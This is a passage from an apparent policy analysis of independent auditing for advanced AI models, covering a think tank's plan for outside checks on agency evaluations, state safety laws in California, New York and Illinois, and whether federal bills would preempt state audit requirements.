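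Qualified people outside the NSA could then catch its mistakes. But the research centers already work for the agencies whose standards they would check, and the public would still see little of the evidence. The plan also would not protect the civilian center from the White House. The plan is a think tank's recommendation, so the administration is free to ignore it.

State laws depend less on a president's wishes. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the safety of advanced models. California's law requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. States can go further and require an independent audit, which would give the auditor access that a developer could not withdraw at will. The audit's value would depend largely on who chose the auditor and whether the state could reject a bad one.

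Congress may limit this option. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's November outline would instead set federal minimums and allow stricter state laws. Under her version, a state could require audits even if the federal center depended on developers' consent.
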